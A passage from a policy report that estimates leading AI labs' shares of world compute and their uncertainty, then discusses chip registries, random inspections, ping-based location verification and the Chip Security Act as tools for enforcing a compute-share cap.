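The intervals are widest for the two labs inside companies that have large AI businesses of their own. A regulator could narrow these intervals considerably by learning from each parent company what fraction of its chips the lab uses.

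In the simulation, OpenAI has more compute than DeepMind in about 60% of draws, assuming that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and roughly follow the distributions the table implies. OpenAI is therefore the best guess for first place, but the evidence is far too weak for a legal finding.

These figures are now almost a year old, and newer spending figures are hard to convert into chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 2.7 million H100e. But Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to rent 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, at which Anthropic's spending would pay for only 1 million H100e. Anthropic probably pays something in between, since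 it rents both expensive capacity from SpaceX and cheap Trainiums. Estimating chips from spending therefore requires the contract prices, or at least a power figure to check the estimate against.

### Chinese developers

All five developers in the table are American. Epoch AI says this is largely because its research is unfinished, and that it knows the US industry better. Its estimates by owner treat Chinese buyers as a group, so they give no share for individual companies such as ByteDance or DeepSeek.

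Each method is harder to apply in China. Analysts' sales figures for Huawei don't show which companies bought the chips. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, while Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia's chips since 2022.

A data center's power capacity is a misleading guide to its compute unless we know which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. That is half the figure for OpenAI's mix of chips, so applying OpenAI's ratio to a Chinese company that used only Huawei chips would overstate its compute by roughly a factor of two.

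Spending data may be more useful for some smaller companies. Epoch AI has separated compute from other costs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at the largest Chinese companies, which also rent chips abroad. Oracle, for example, rents compute outside China to ByteDance, and the estimates by owner count those chips as Oracle's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using compute without customer-identity rules or something similar.

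The national total still limits what any one Chinese company could have owned. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China was 1.12 million chips, most of them slower than an H100. Even if each counted as a full H100e, and smuggled chips added another 1.6 million, all Chinese companies together would have owned about 2.7 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. No Chinese company could therefore have exceeded a 16% cap on ownership. The same reasoning doesn't work for a cap on use, because the total excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

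## How much error a measured share carries

The intervals in the last section show how uncertain each developer's compute is. Uncertainty in the world total also affects a share, and some errors are not included in any interval.

A measured share can be wrong because its inputs are uncertain, because people disagree about what to count, or because a source is biased or missing. A 90% interval covers only the errors the estimator modeled, which are mainly uncertain inputs, plus any allowance for biased or missing sources.

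### What the intervals cover

OpenAI's power figures are the simplest example of an uncertain input. OpenAI rounded them to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 0.05 GW. That is 25% of the 0.2 GW for 2023 but less than 3% of the 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI measured the bars on OpenAI's chart, but their heights matched the rounded numbers, so the chart added no precision. The published interval already allows for this error.

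More evidence can't settle a dispute about definitions. Epoch AI could assign a probability to whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW includes cooling, because that is a question of fact. But it had to choose whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models as OpenAI's. It left them out, and its interval is conditional on that choice. Including them could raise the central estimate to 2.18 million H100e, about the top of the current interval. For DeepMind, Epoch AI considers its uncertainty about Google's chips large enough to cover the unclear boundary between DeepMind's work and the rest of Google's. That is reasonable for research, but a legal rule could draw the boundary somewhere Epoch AI didn't consider.

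An interval reflects a source's bias only if the estimator allows for it, as Epoch AI did when it used a rival's figure for Anthropic's power. A cap could also reverse the bias, because a company that now quotes its power capacity to impress investors would have a reason to understate it to a regulator.

Missing evidence is harder to allow for. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave smuggled chips out of China's total, so the interval around that total does not account for them. Epoch AI gives no interval for some figures because it has no probability model for them, and it warns that a missing interval does not mean it is certain.

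Each interval also assumes that the estimator chose the right method. For the end of 2024, the spending method's estimate for OpenAI (506,000 H100e, with an interval of 297,000 to 773,000) is above the power method's interval (276,000 to 485,000). Giving the two methods equal weight would produce an interval of roughly 280,000 to 700,000.

### From two ranges to one share

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100e. The world's operating total was between about 12 million, if chips took two quarters to install, and 20 million, if they took no time. Suppose that both are 90% ranges and that their errors are independent, so overestimating one makes overestimating the other neither more nor less likely. The geometric midpoint of the world range is about 15.5 million, since going from 12 to 15.5 million and from 15.5 to 20 million are both increases of about 29%. Dividing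 OpenAI's central estimate of 1.74 million by 15.5 million gives a central share of about 11%.

Dividing the lowest value for OpenAI by the highest for the world, and the reverse, gives 6% to 18%, which is too wide because both extremes are unlikely at once. A better method uses the ratio *R* of the top of each range to the bottom:

$$\ln R_{\text{share}} = \sqrt{(\ln R_{\text{company}})^2 + (\ln R_{\text{world}})^2}$$

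This assumes that proportional errors roughly follow a bell curve. OpenAI's ratio is 2.19 / 1.25 = 1.75 and the world's is 20 / 12 = 1.67. The formula gives a ratio of 2.13 for the share, so OpenAI's interval runs from about 7.5% to 16%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 2.92.

The table repeats the calculation for the other developers. For SpaceXAI, it uses the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates, 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The decimals make the columns easier to compare but don't mean the estimates are that precise. The last column shows how much of the sum under the square root comes from the world total.

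| Developer | Central share | 90% interval if the world total is exactly 15.5 million | 90% interval if it is 12–20 million | Part of the uncertainty due to the world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 8.1–14.1% | 7.5–16.0% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | 10.2% | 6.5–16.5% | 6.0–17.4% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 7.7% | 5.4–11.1% | 5.0–12.0% | 34% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6.4% | 3.9–10.6% | 3.7–11.2% | 21% |
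| SpaceXAI | 4.1% | 3.8–5.1% | 3.1–5.7% | 75% |

Most of the uncertainty in DeepMind's share comes from its fraction of Google's chips, so a perfect count of the world's chips would barely narrow the interval. If Google disclosed the exact fraction, the interval would shrink to about 7–15%, even with the world total still uncertain.

By contrast, SpaceXAI's own compute is known fairly well, so most of the uncertainty in its share comes from the world total. Its interval covers few percentage points partly because the company is small, but it is also proportionally narrower than DeepMind's. The top of SpaceXAI's interval is 1.8 times the bottom, compared with 2.9 times for DeepMind.

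### Errors that cancel

The errors in estimates of a company's compute and of the world total are often related. If the same mistake makes both too high, much of the error cancels out when you divide one by the other to get the share.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If Nvidia had actually sold 10% more, or 14.3 million, the world total would be 21.3 million. A company that bought a tenth of Nvidia's chips and no others would then have 1.43 million H100e instead of 1.3 million, but its share would rise only from 6.5% to 6.7%. A 10% error in its holdings therefore becomes a 3% error in its share. If all the world's chips came from Nvidia, the error would cancel completely.

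The same mistake affects Google differently, because about three-quarters of its compute is in TPUs. With 10% more Nvidia chips in the world, Google's holdings would rise by only about 2% and its share would fall from 24.9% to 24.0%. OpenAI's estimated holdings would not rise at all, because the estimate comes from electricity use and depends on the mix of chips Nvidia sold but not on the number. Its share would therefore fall by 6%.

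The deployment lag matters more. If chips take longer to install, fewer of the world's chips are running, and more of OpenAI's running chips are older ones, which do less computation per watt. With a lag of half a quarter, OpenAI would be running about 2.02 million H100e out of about 18 million worldwide, or 11.2%. With a lag of two quarters, it would be running 1.44 million out of 12 million, or 12%. The longer lag lowers both estimates considerably, so the share hardly changes. Treating the two effects as unrelated would allow a long lag for OpenAI and a short one for everyone else, or the reverse, and the share could then range from 8% to 17%.

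If the lag accounts for most of the uncertainty in the world total, allowing for this link narrows OpenAI's interval from 7.5–16% to very roughly 8.5–14.5%. This assumes OpenAI's suppliers install chips about as quickly as everyone else. If they install them faster, less of the error cancels.

DeepMind's share also changes little with the lag. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute from the chips Google owns, so a longer lag lowers both DeepMind's figure and the world's. Its share would be about 11% with the short lag and 10.5% with the long one. SpaceXAI's share changes more, because the evidence for its compute is mostly about chips already running. A longer lag lowers only the world total, which raises SpaceXAI's share from 3.5% to 5.3%.

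A company's own chips are also part of the world total, so an error in counting them changes its share by a smaller percentage. If Google had 5.5 million H100e instead of 5 million and everyone else's holdings were unchanged, the total would be 20.5 million. Google's share would rise from 25% to 26.8%, which is a 7% increase for a 10% error. This effect is small for a company with a small share.

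Errors can also add up when they tend to go in the same direction. DeepMind uses some of the chips in Google's cloud business and some of the chips Google keeps for itself. Epoch AI assumes that if it has underestimated DeepMind's share of one group, it has probably underestimated DeepMind's share of the other too. Without that assumption, the interval for DeepMind's fraction of Google's chips would be about a fifth narrower.

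The opposite problem arises when a model treats related numbers as unrelated. Epoch AI's model of Anthropic samples the company's total power and the fraction used by Trainium2 chips independently. At the high end of both ranges, 1.9 GW and 70%, Anthropic's Trainium2s would use 1.33 GW, which is more than the roughly 1.2 GW that all the Trainium2s Amazon had deployed by early 2026 would use. Such combinations are rare in the simulation and have little effect on the interval, but a regulator could exclude them.

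### Ranking companies whose intervals overlap

In the table, Anthropic's share runs from 5.0% to 12.0% and SpaceXAI's from 3.1% to 5.7%. These intervals overlap only because both include the error in the world total, which is the same for both companies. The interval for Anthropic's compute alone starts at 842,000 H100e and SpaceXAI's ends at 787,000, so Anthropic almost certainly had more compute.

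The ranking of two companies may be fairly clear even when their intervals overlap. OpenAI's interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e and Anthropic's from 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic would be ahead only if its estimate were well below the truth and OpenAI's well above it, or if one of the errors were very large. If the errors are independent, OpenAI has more compute in about nine out of ten draws.

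The odds are probably better than that, because some of the errors affect both companies' estimates. OpenAI's investor memo compared Anthropic's 1.4 GW with OpenAI's 1.9 GW. If both figures include cooling, both companies have less compute than estimated, but OpenAI is still ahead. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's lead almost certain, partly because OpenAI's cumulative fundraising was about 50% greater than Anthropic's in 2025.

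Other rankings are less certain than the intervals suggest. DeepMind has more compute than Anthropic in about four out of five simulated draws if the errors are independent. But Anthropic rents chips from Google, and DeepMind can't use the chips Anthropic rents. If Anthropic used more of Google's chips than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate for Anthropic might be too low and the one for DeepMind too high. To rank two companies, a regulator should simulate their compute together and count how often each has more.

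### Checking old estimates against newer ones

Two sets of estimates of compute at the end of 2024 show how much such figures can change. Dean published one in April 2025, and Epoch AI published the other in September 2026 with the benefit of later evidence. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so comparing the two doesn't show how far either was from the truth. The shares below use each source's total for all chips sold, which was 8.5 million H100e for Dean and about 6.7 million for Epoch AI.

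| Company | April 2025 estimate | September 2026 estimate (90% interval) | Share in April 2025 | Share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (used) | 460,000 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Anthropic (used) | 360,000 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| xAI (used) | 200,000 | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Google (owned) | 1.8 million | 1.36 million (1.09–1.71 million) | 21% | 20% |
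| Meta (owned) | 1.1 million | 829,000 (658,000–1.05 million) | 13% | 12% |

Dean's estimates for Google and Meta were about a third higher than Epoch AI's and above the top of its 90% intervals. But Dean's world total was also 27% higher, so the companies' shares hardly differed. For xAI, the two estimates of its chips agreed to within 2%, but its share was about a fifth lower in Dean's figures because the world total was higher. A regulator that combined an accurate count of a company's chips with someone else's world total could get the company's share wrong for the same reason.

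Dean's figure for OpenAI was 20% higher than Epoch AI's preferred estimate but within its interval. Dean worked from reports of OpenAI's costs, and 460,000 lies between the results of Epoch AI's power and spending methods.

The clearest error is in Dean's estimate for Anthropic, which was 72% higher than Epoch AI's. Dean attributed much of Anthropic's compute to a recently added cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. At 0.66 H100e each, the full cluster would have had 264,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's later estimate for the entire company. Dean probably counted many chips before they were running. Epoch AI based its estimate on Anthropic's reported cloud spending, which was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour.

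Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier labs inside Google and Meta differ in two ways that partly offset each other. Dean assumed that each lab used about 30% of its parent company's chips, which gives DeepMind about 540,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumed a higher fraction, 44%, but applied it only to the chips Google had in operation, and got 420,000. Epoch AI's interval, from 214,000 to 775,000, is wide enough to include almost any reasonable guess.

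Forecasts did worse than estimates of the recent past. xAI had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers, so Dean expected it to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and finish the year with about 1.5 million. Its two Colossus sites had only about 554,000 by then and reached 1.4 million in mid-2026. The announcement was a fairly good guide to how much compute xAI would build but not to when it would be running. Dean's forecast for Google was too low, implying about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates 5 million.

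### Anthropic's filing as a check

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned share sale, allows a more direct test. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* gave the company's second-quarter revenue forecast as $10.9 billion, up 130% from the first quarter. These figures imply that Anthropic would spend about $9.5 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Both articles drew on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one source.

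EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the actual figure from the filing as $8.945 billion. The comparison below combines this figure with the second-quarter figures that Forlini took from the filing.

| | May 2026 reports | October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, first quarter | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Compute spending, second quarter | $6.1 billion (forecast) | $5.6 billion |
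| Compute per dollar of revenue, first quarter | 71 cents | 71 cents |
| Compute per dollar of revenue, second quarter | 56 cents (forecast) | 48 cents |

The reports were almost exactly right about the quarter that had ended, but the forecast for the next quarter was 9% too high. Global Data Center Hub notes that the filing's figures for 2026 are unaudited, so they could still change slightly.

The press figure of $6.8 billion for 2025 also looks about right. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 160% of its revenue that year. If revenue was $4.5 billion, as earlier reports said, those costs were about $7.2 billion. That is well within the 20% error that Epoch AI allowed for.

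Accurate spending figures still leave the number of chips uncertain. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, so the reported total for the year leaves about $4.5 billion for the second half. Interpolating between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 gives a rate of about $12 billion a year at the end of December, a little below the upper limit of $13.2 billion worked out earlier. The number of chips this would pay for depends on the price:

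- At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that fits OpenAI's spending, Anthropic had about 810,000 H100e, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.
- At $1.34, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Meta paid for rented compute, it had about 1.02 million.
- At $1.15, it had 1.19 million, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

The lowest price is possible because Anthropic uses many cheaper chips, but the filing suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. This is surprising because the estimate is based on a memo from OpenAI, which had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Knowing a source's motive is therefore not enough to correct its figures.

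The filing also supports Epoch AI's assumption that most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. Partly on that basis, Epoch AI estimated that cloud partners' sales of Anthropic's models used only about 10% of the company's compute in 2025. Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

The filing doesn't appear to state Anthropic's operating capacity in either power or chips. Forlini and Global Data Center Hub describe Anthropic's compute commitments in dollars and name four chip families (Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD) without saying how many of each. The dollar totals are also hard to use. Forlini reports up to $567 billion of future spending, while Downing's headline refers to $800 billion of chip contracts. Global Data Center Hub explains that published totals differ because they measure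 different things, and that the filing's own measures overlap, so readers can't simply add them.

Converting spending into chips has become harder since then, because Anthropic now buys compute at widely varying prices. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on costlier short-term compute in the latest quarter, about half of its compute spending. Google's deal with SpaceX implies a price of $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid that price for the short-term compute and $1.34 for the rest, the short-term compute made up less than a quarter of the compute it bought.

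A confirmed figure for Anthropic's IT power would have been more useful than this accounting. If Anthropic had confirmed that it had 1,377 MW at the end of 2025, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, only the conversion from power to chips would still be uncertain. The 90% interval for its compute would shrink from 0.84–1.72 million H100e to about 1.03–1.40 million.

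## Registering chips and checking where they are

Public estimates of the number of chips are based on revenue, electricity or rent. A chip registry would instead list each chip and its owner. Most published registry designs are meant to stop smuggling or verify treaties, so they would need some changes to support a cap on compute share.

### Following a chip from the factory

The best place to start a chip's registry entry is the packaging plant, which joins the silicon to its memory. Each finished chip then gets one entry. If the registry listed pieces of silicon instead, every Blackwell GPU would appear twice because it contains two.

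According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, fewer than two dozen facilities could produce advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already marked the chips with unique numbers that were relatively hard to remove. A printed number is weak proof of identity, because someone could copy it onto another chip. Sastry and colleagues say it is an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply without harming the chip. Recent AI chips can also identify themselves electronically by signing a message with a secret key stored inside them. The registry could list each chip's serial number with the information needed to check its signature.

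The chip then often changes hands several times before it reaches its user. It might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The seller and the buyer should both report each transfer so that the regulator can compare their reports. Anthropic's filings show why one report isn't enough. Only four of its eighteen compute relationships were disclosed by both Anthropic and the partner.

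*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, so sellers would want to make sure that buyers register the chips they buy. Ownership can also change without any chip moving, when one company buys another. The registry would then have to update the ultimate parent of every chip the acquired company owns.

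The last event is retirement. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes requiring owners to report chips that they resell, destroy or lose. CNAS estimated that about 5% of AI chips in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, owners of 20 million chips would report a million failures a year, and a company near the cap could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. The regulator could prevent this by keeping each entry open until the designer or a licensed recycler confirmed receiving the dead chip.

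Random inspections would test whether the entries are true. Under the CNAS plan, the US export control agency (BIS) would pick serial numbers at random every two weeks and order the owners to mail those chips to a nearby US government office. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. If a chip failed the inspection or never arrived, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners.

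### The fields that a share calculation needs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording each chip's serial number, ownership history, location, declared use and transfers. These fields are enough to trace a smuggled chip, but a share cap requires a few more.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Serial number and electronic identity | Counts each chip once |
| Chip model | Converts the chip into H100e or TPP |
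| Legal owner and ultimate parent | Gives each group's share of ownership |
| Company entitled to use the chip, with the lease's start and end dates | Gives each group's share of use |
| Status (in transit, stored, running or retired) | Separates chips sold from chips in operation |
| Date of every change | Lets the regulator measure the company and the world on the same day |
| Site | Gives inspectors a place to look |

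The lease field would be the hardest to keep current. A cloud provider may move a chip from one customer to another within an hour, so the registry should record only long-term rentals and leave short ones to the provider's own records.

The registry would also contain details of every company's fleet that would be useful to its rivals. Sastry and colleagues raise the question of privacy and suggest tracking only certain chips or large quantities. A regulator could keep individual entries secret and publish only the totals.

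### Cost and feasibility

CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million, mostly to set up the registry. A full program able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost about $11 million annually, including $9.9 million for 33 staff. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and the full program would cost about 2.4% of that. CNAS's estimate covers only exported chips, but a share cap also has to cover chips that never leave the United States.

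Inspections would disrupt data centers only slightly. CNAS proposed inspecting one chip in every 2,000 each year. About 100 of those 2,000 would fail in that time anyway, and data centers already have routines for replacing failed chips.

The research group Convergence Analysis concluded that registering chips when they are first sold would be easy, because only two or three American vendors would have to comply. Tracking resales would be much harder. The US has rules for reporting some transfers by American organizations, but no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The US could threaten to cut such companies off from American technology, though Convergence Analysis expects that allies would object.

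In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates a registry as a near-term measure, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips that securely count their own operations are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of them are in use.

Two designs go well beyond a list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) would have chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could compare with the owner's records. This plan still depends on an accurate count, since an owner could otherwise hide some chips and present only the rest for inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would move chips from small clusters into monitored facilities without changing who owns them.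 Both designs are meant for policing what developers do with their chips. A share cap needs only a reliable count, so the cheaper CNAS design is a better starting point.

### Chips that a registry would miss

A registry that started tomorrow would contain none of the chips already in use. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate. The number is now in the tens of millions. Owners would have to declare their existing chips, and the regulator could compare the declarations with the designers' sales records.

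Chips made before the registry began would become a smaller share of the total as the stock grew. With 2.6-fold annual growth, they would be 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, they would still be 44% after two years.

Custom chips that their designer never sells are a more serious gap. Through 2025, a registry based on sales would have missed every TPU and Trainium. TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's roughly 5 million H100e. Leaving out those 3.75 million would cut Google's recorded holdings to 1.25 million and the world total from 20 million to 16.25 million, so Google's share would appear to be 8% instead of 25%. Convergence Analysis's two or three vendors would therefore not be enough for a share cap, and registry entries should begin at the packaging plant.

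Manufacturers outside the regulator's jurisdiction would not report. A US registry would have no entries for the chips that Huawei and Cambricon make in China, so the regulator would have to add an estimate for them, with its range, to the world total. Even a cooperative factory can have the wrong customer in its records. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

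The last gap is unreported transfers, including smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace several routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

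Estimates of the scale vary widely. The first row below comes from the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Tavenner quotes the estimate in the second row.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Quoted by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | over 450,000 chips | none given |
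| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 300,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the smugglers who were caught. Feldgoise says that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Feldgoise points out that the total depends greatly on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with 50% hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

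Smuggling matters for a share cap mainly because it leaves chips registered to the wrong owner. The registry would still list a smuggled chip under the last owner who reported it, so a reseller's share would be too high and the real holder's too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world total, so even if one company had received all of them, smuggling alone would not have brought it near a 16% cap.

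### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to check every chip to find out whether the registry is reliable. Suppose that 1% of its entries are false. One random check then has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, and 229 checks have a $0.99^{229}$, or 10%, chance of finding nothing wrong. The regulator therefore has a 90% chance of catching at least one false entry. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the entries are false, the number of checks needed to catch at least one with probability $p$ is:

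$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| False entries | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 58 | 90 |
| 1% | 229 | 298 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,301 | 2,994 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the registry. Finding a 1% rate of false entries takes 229 checks whether the registry has 1 million chips or 50 million. CNAS's number of inspections grows with the stock of chips because CNAS wanted to detect a fixed quantity of 10,000 smuggled chips, enough for a large training cluster at the time. That quantity is 1% of 1 million chips but 0.1% of 10 million, and a smaller share takes more inspections to detect.

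A share cap limits a company's fraction of the world's compute, so the table is easy to apply. If 1% of the world's compute belongs to a company but is registered under other names, the company's true share is one percentage point higher than the registry shows. A regulator that needs to know shares to within one percentage point can work with a few hundred checks. It should be more likely to select faster chips, since a false entry for a GB200 hides 2.53 times as much compute as one for an H100.

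Choosing where to look reduces the work further. Suppose a company has 3 million registered chips out of 20 million, each worth one H100e, and secretly controls another 240,000 that the registry lists under small shell companies. Its share appears to be 15% but is 16.2%, just over the cap. The false entries are 1.2% of the registry, so a 90% chance of finding at least one requires 191 checks spread across all owners. If small owners hold 3.2 million chips in total, 7.5% of their entries are false, and 30 checks among small owners give the same chance.

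One false entry shows that a problem exists, but not how large it is. If the regulator finds three false entries in 229 checks, its best estimate of the error rate is 1.3%, with a 90% interval from about 0.4% to 3.4%. The regulator would need a larger sample before concluding that the errors had pushed anyone over the cap.

Sampling the registry also can't find chips that aren't in it. To find those, inspectors have to choose chips from a data center's racks and look up their serial numbers in the registry. Some false entries would pass a physical check. If a shell company holds a chip for someone else, the registry may list the right location but the wrong controller, and the company could still mail in the chip on request. Detecting that requires contracts and ownership records as well as the chip.

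### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A regulator can check some entries without physically inspecting the chips. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

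Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

$$\text{maximum distance} = \frac{300 \text{ km per millisecond} \times \text{delay}}{2}$$

A chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 600 km, since light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and signing the reply takes time.

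A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a congested network. Cheaters can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but they can't make the signal travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

Satellite positioning (GPS) is more precise than timing but less suitable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors timing because it is more secure, despite being less precise. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommended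 combining it with a central chip registry.

The weak point is the secret key, which someone with physical access to a chip might be able to compromise. The replies would then no longer prove which chip sent them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

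To enforce a share cap, a regulator would use pings mainly to confirm that registered chips still exist and are running. If the registry lists 200,000 chips at a site and only 150,000 reply, the regulator can ask about the other 50,000. The owner might have switched them off, put them in storage or sold them.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged the available methods for enforcing export controls by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found that only two methods met all four criteria.

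| Method | How it works | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | A server times the chip's signed reply | Meets all four criteria |
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends the chip to an office | Falls short on security |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Falls short on security |
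| Inventory tools | The owner's software tracks its chips | Falls short on security |
| GPS | The chip's position comes from satellites | Falls short on security |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects to suggest its location | Falls short on security |

The result counts against the CNAS plan, which relied on mail-in inspections to keep costs down. Avellar is also wary of video, because an owner could stage the scene or generate it with AI. A regulator that adopted CNAS's sampling method would therefore do better to send inspectors to the chips, even though each visit would cost more.

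CSET also simulated over 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. According to Tavenner's interview, on-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It describes the cost of ping-based verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's figure of under $1 million is for a basic software system, while CSET was considering a national program with servers, reporting and investigations.

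CSET expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One, according to Avellar, is that pings reveal little about chips that are being shipped or stored and haven't yet been switched on. A company could stockpile many chips before switching them on, so a cap on ownership can't rely on pings alone.

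CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that one body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body would need a current record of every chip and its intended site, which would provide most of what a registry needs.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track a chip's location under the draft: facility inspections, company attestations and pings, which are the strictest of the three.

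The act is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to add the act to the annual defense bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the act was in the House's final version by December 9 and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

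The chip industry opposes the act's tracking requirements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this account.

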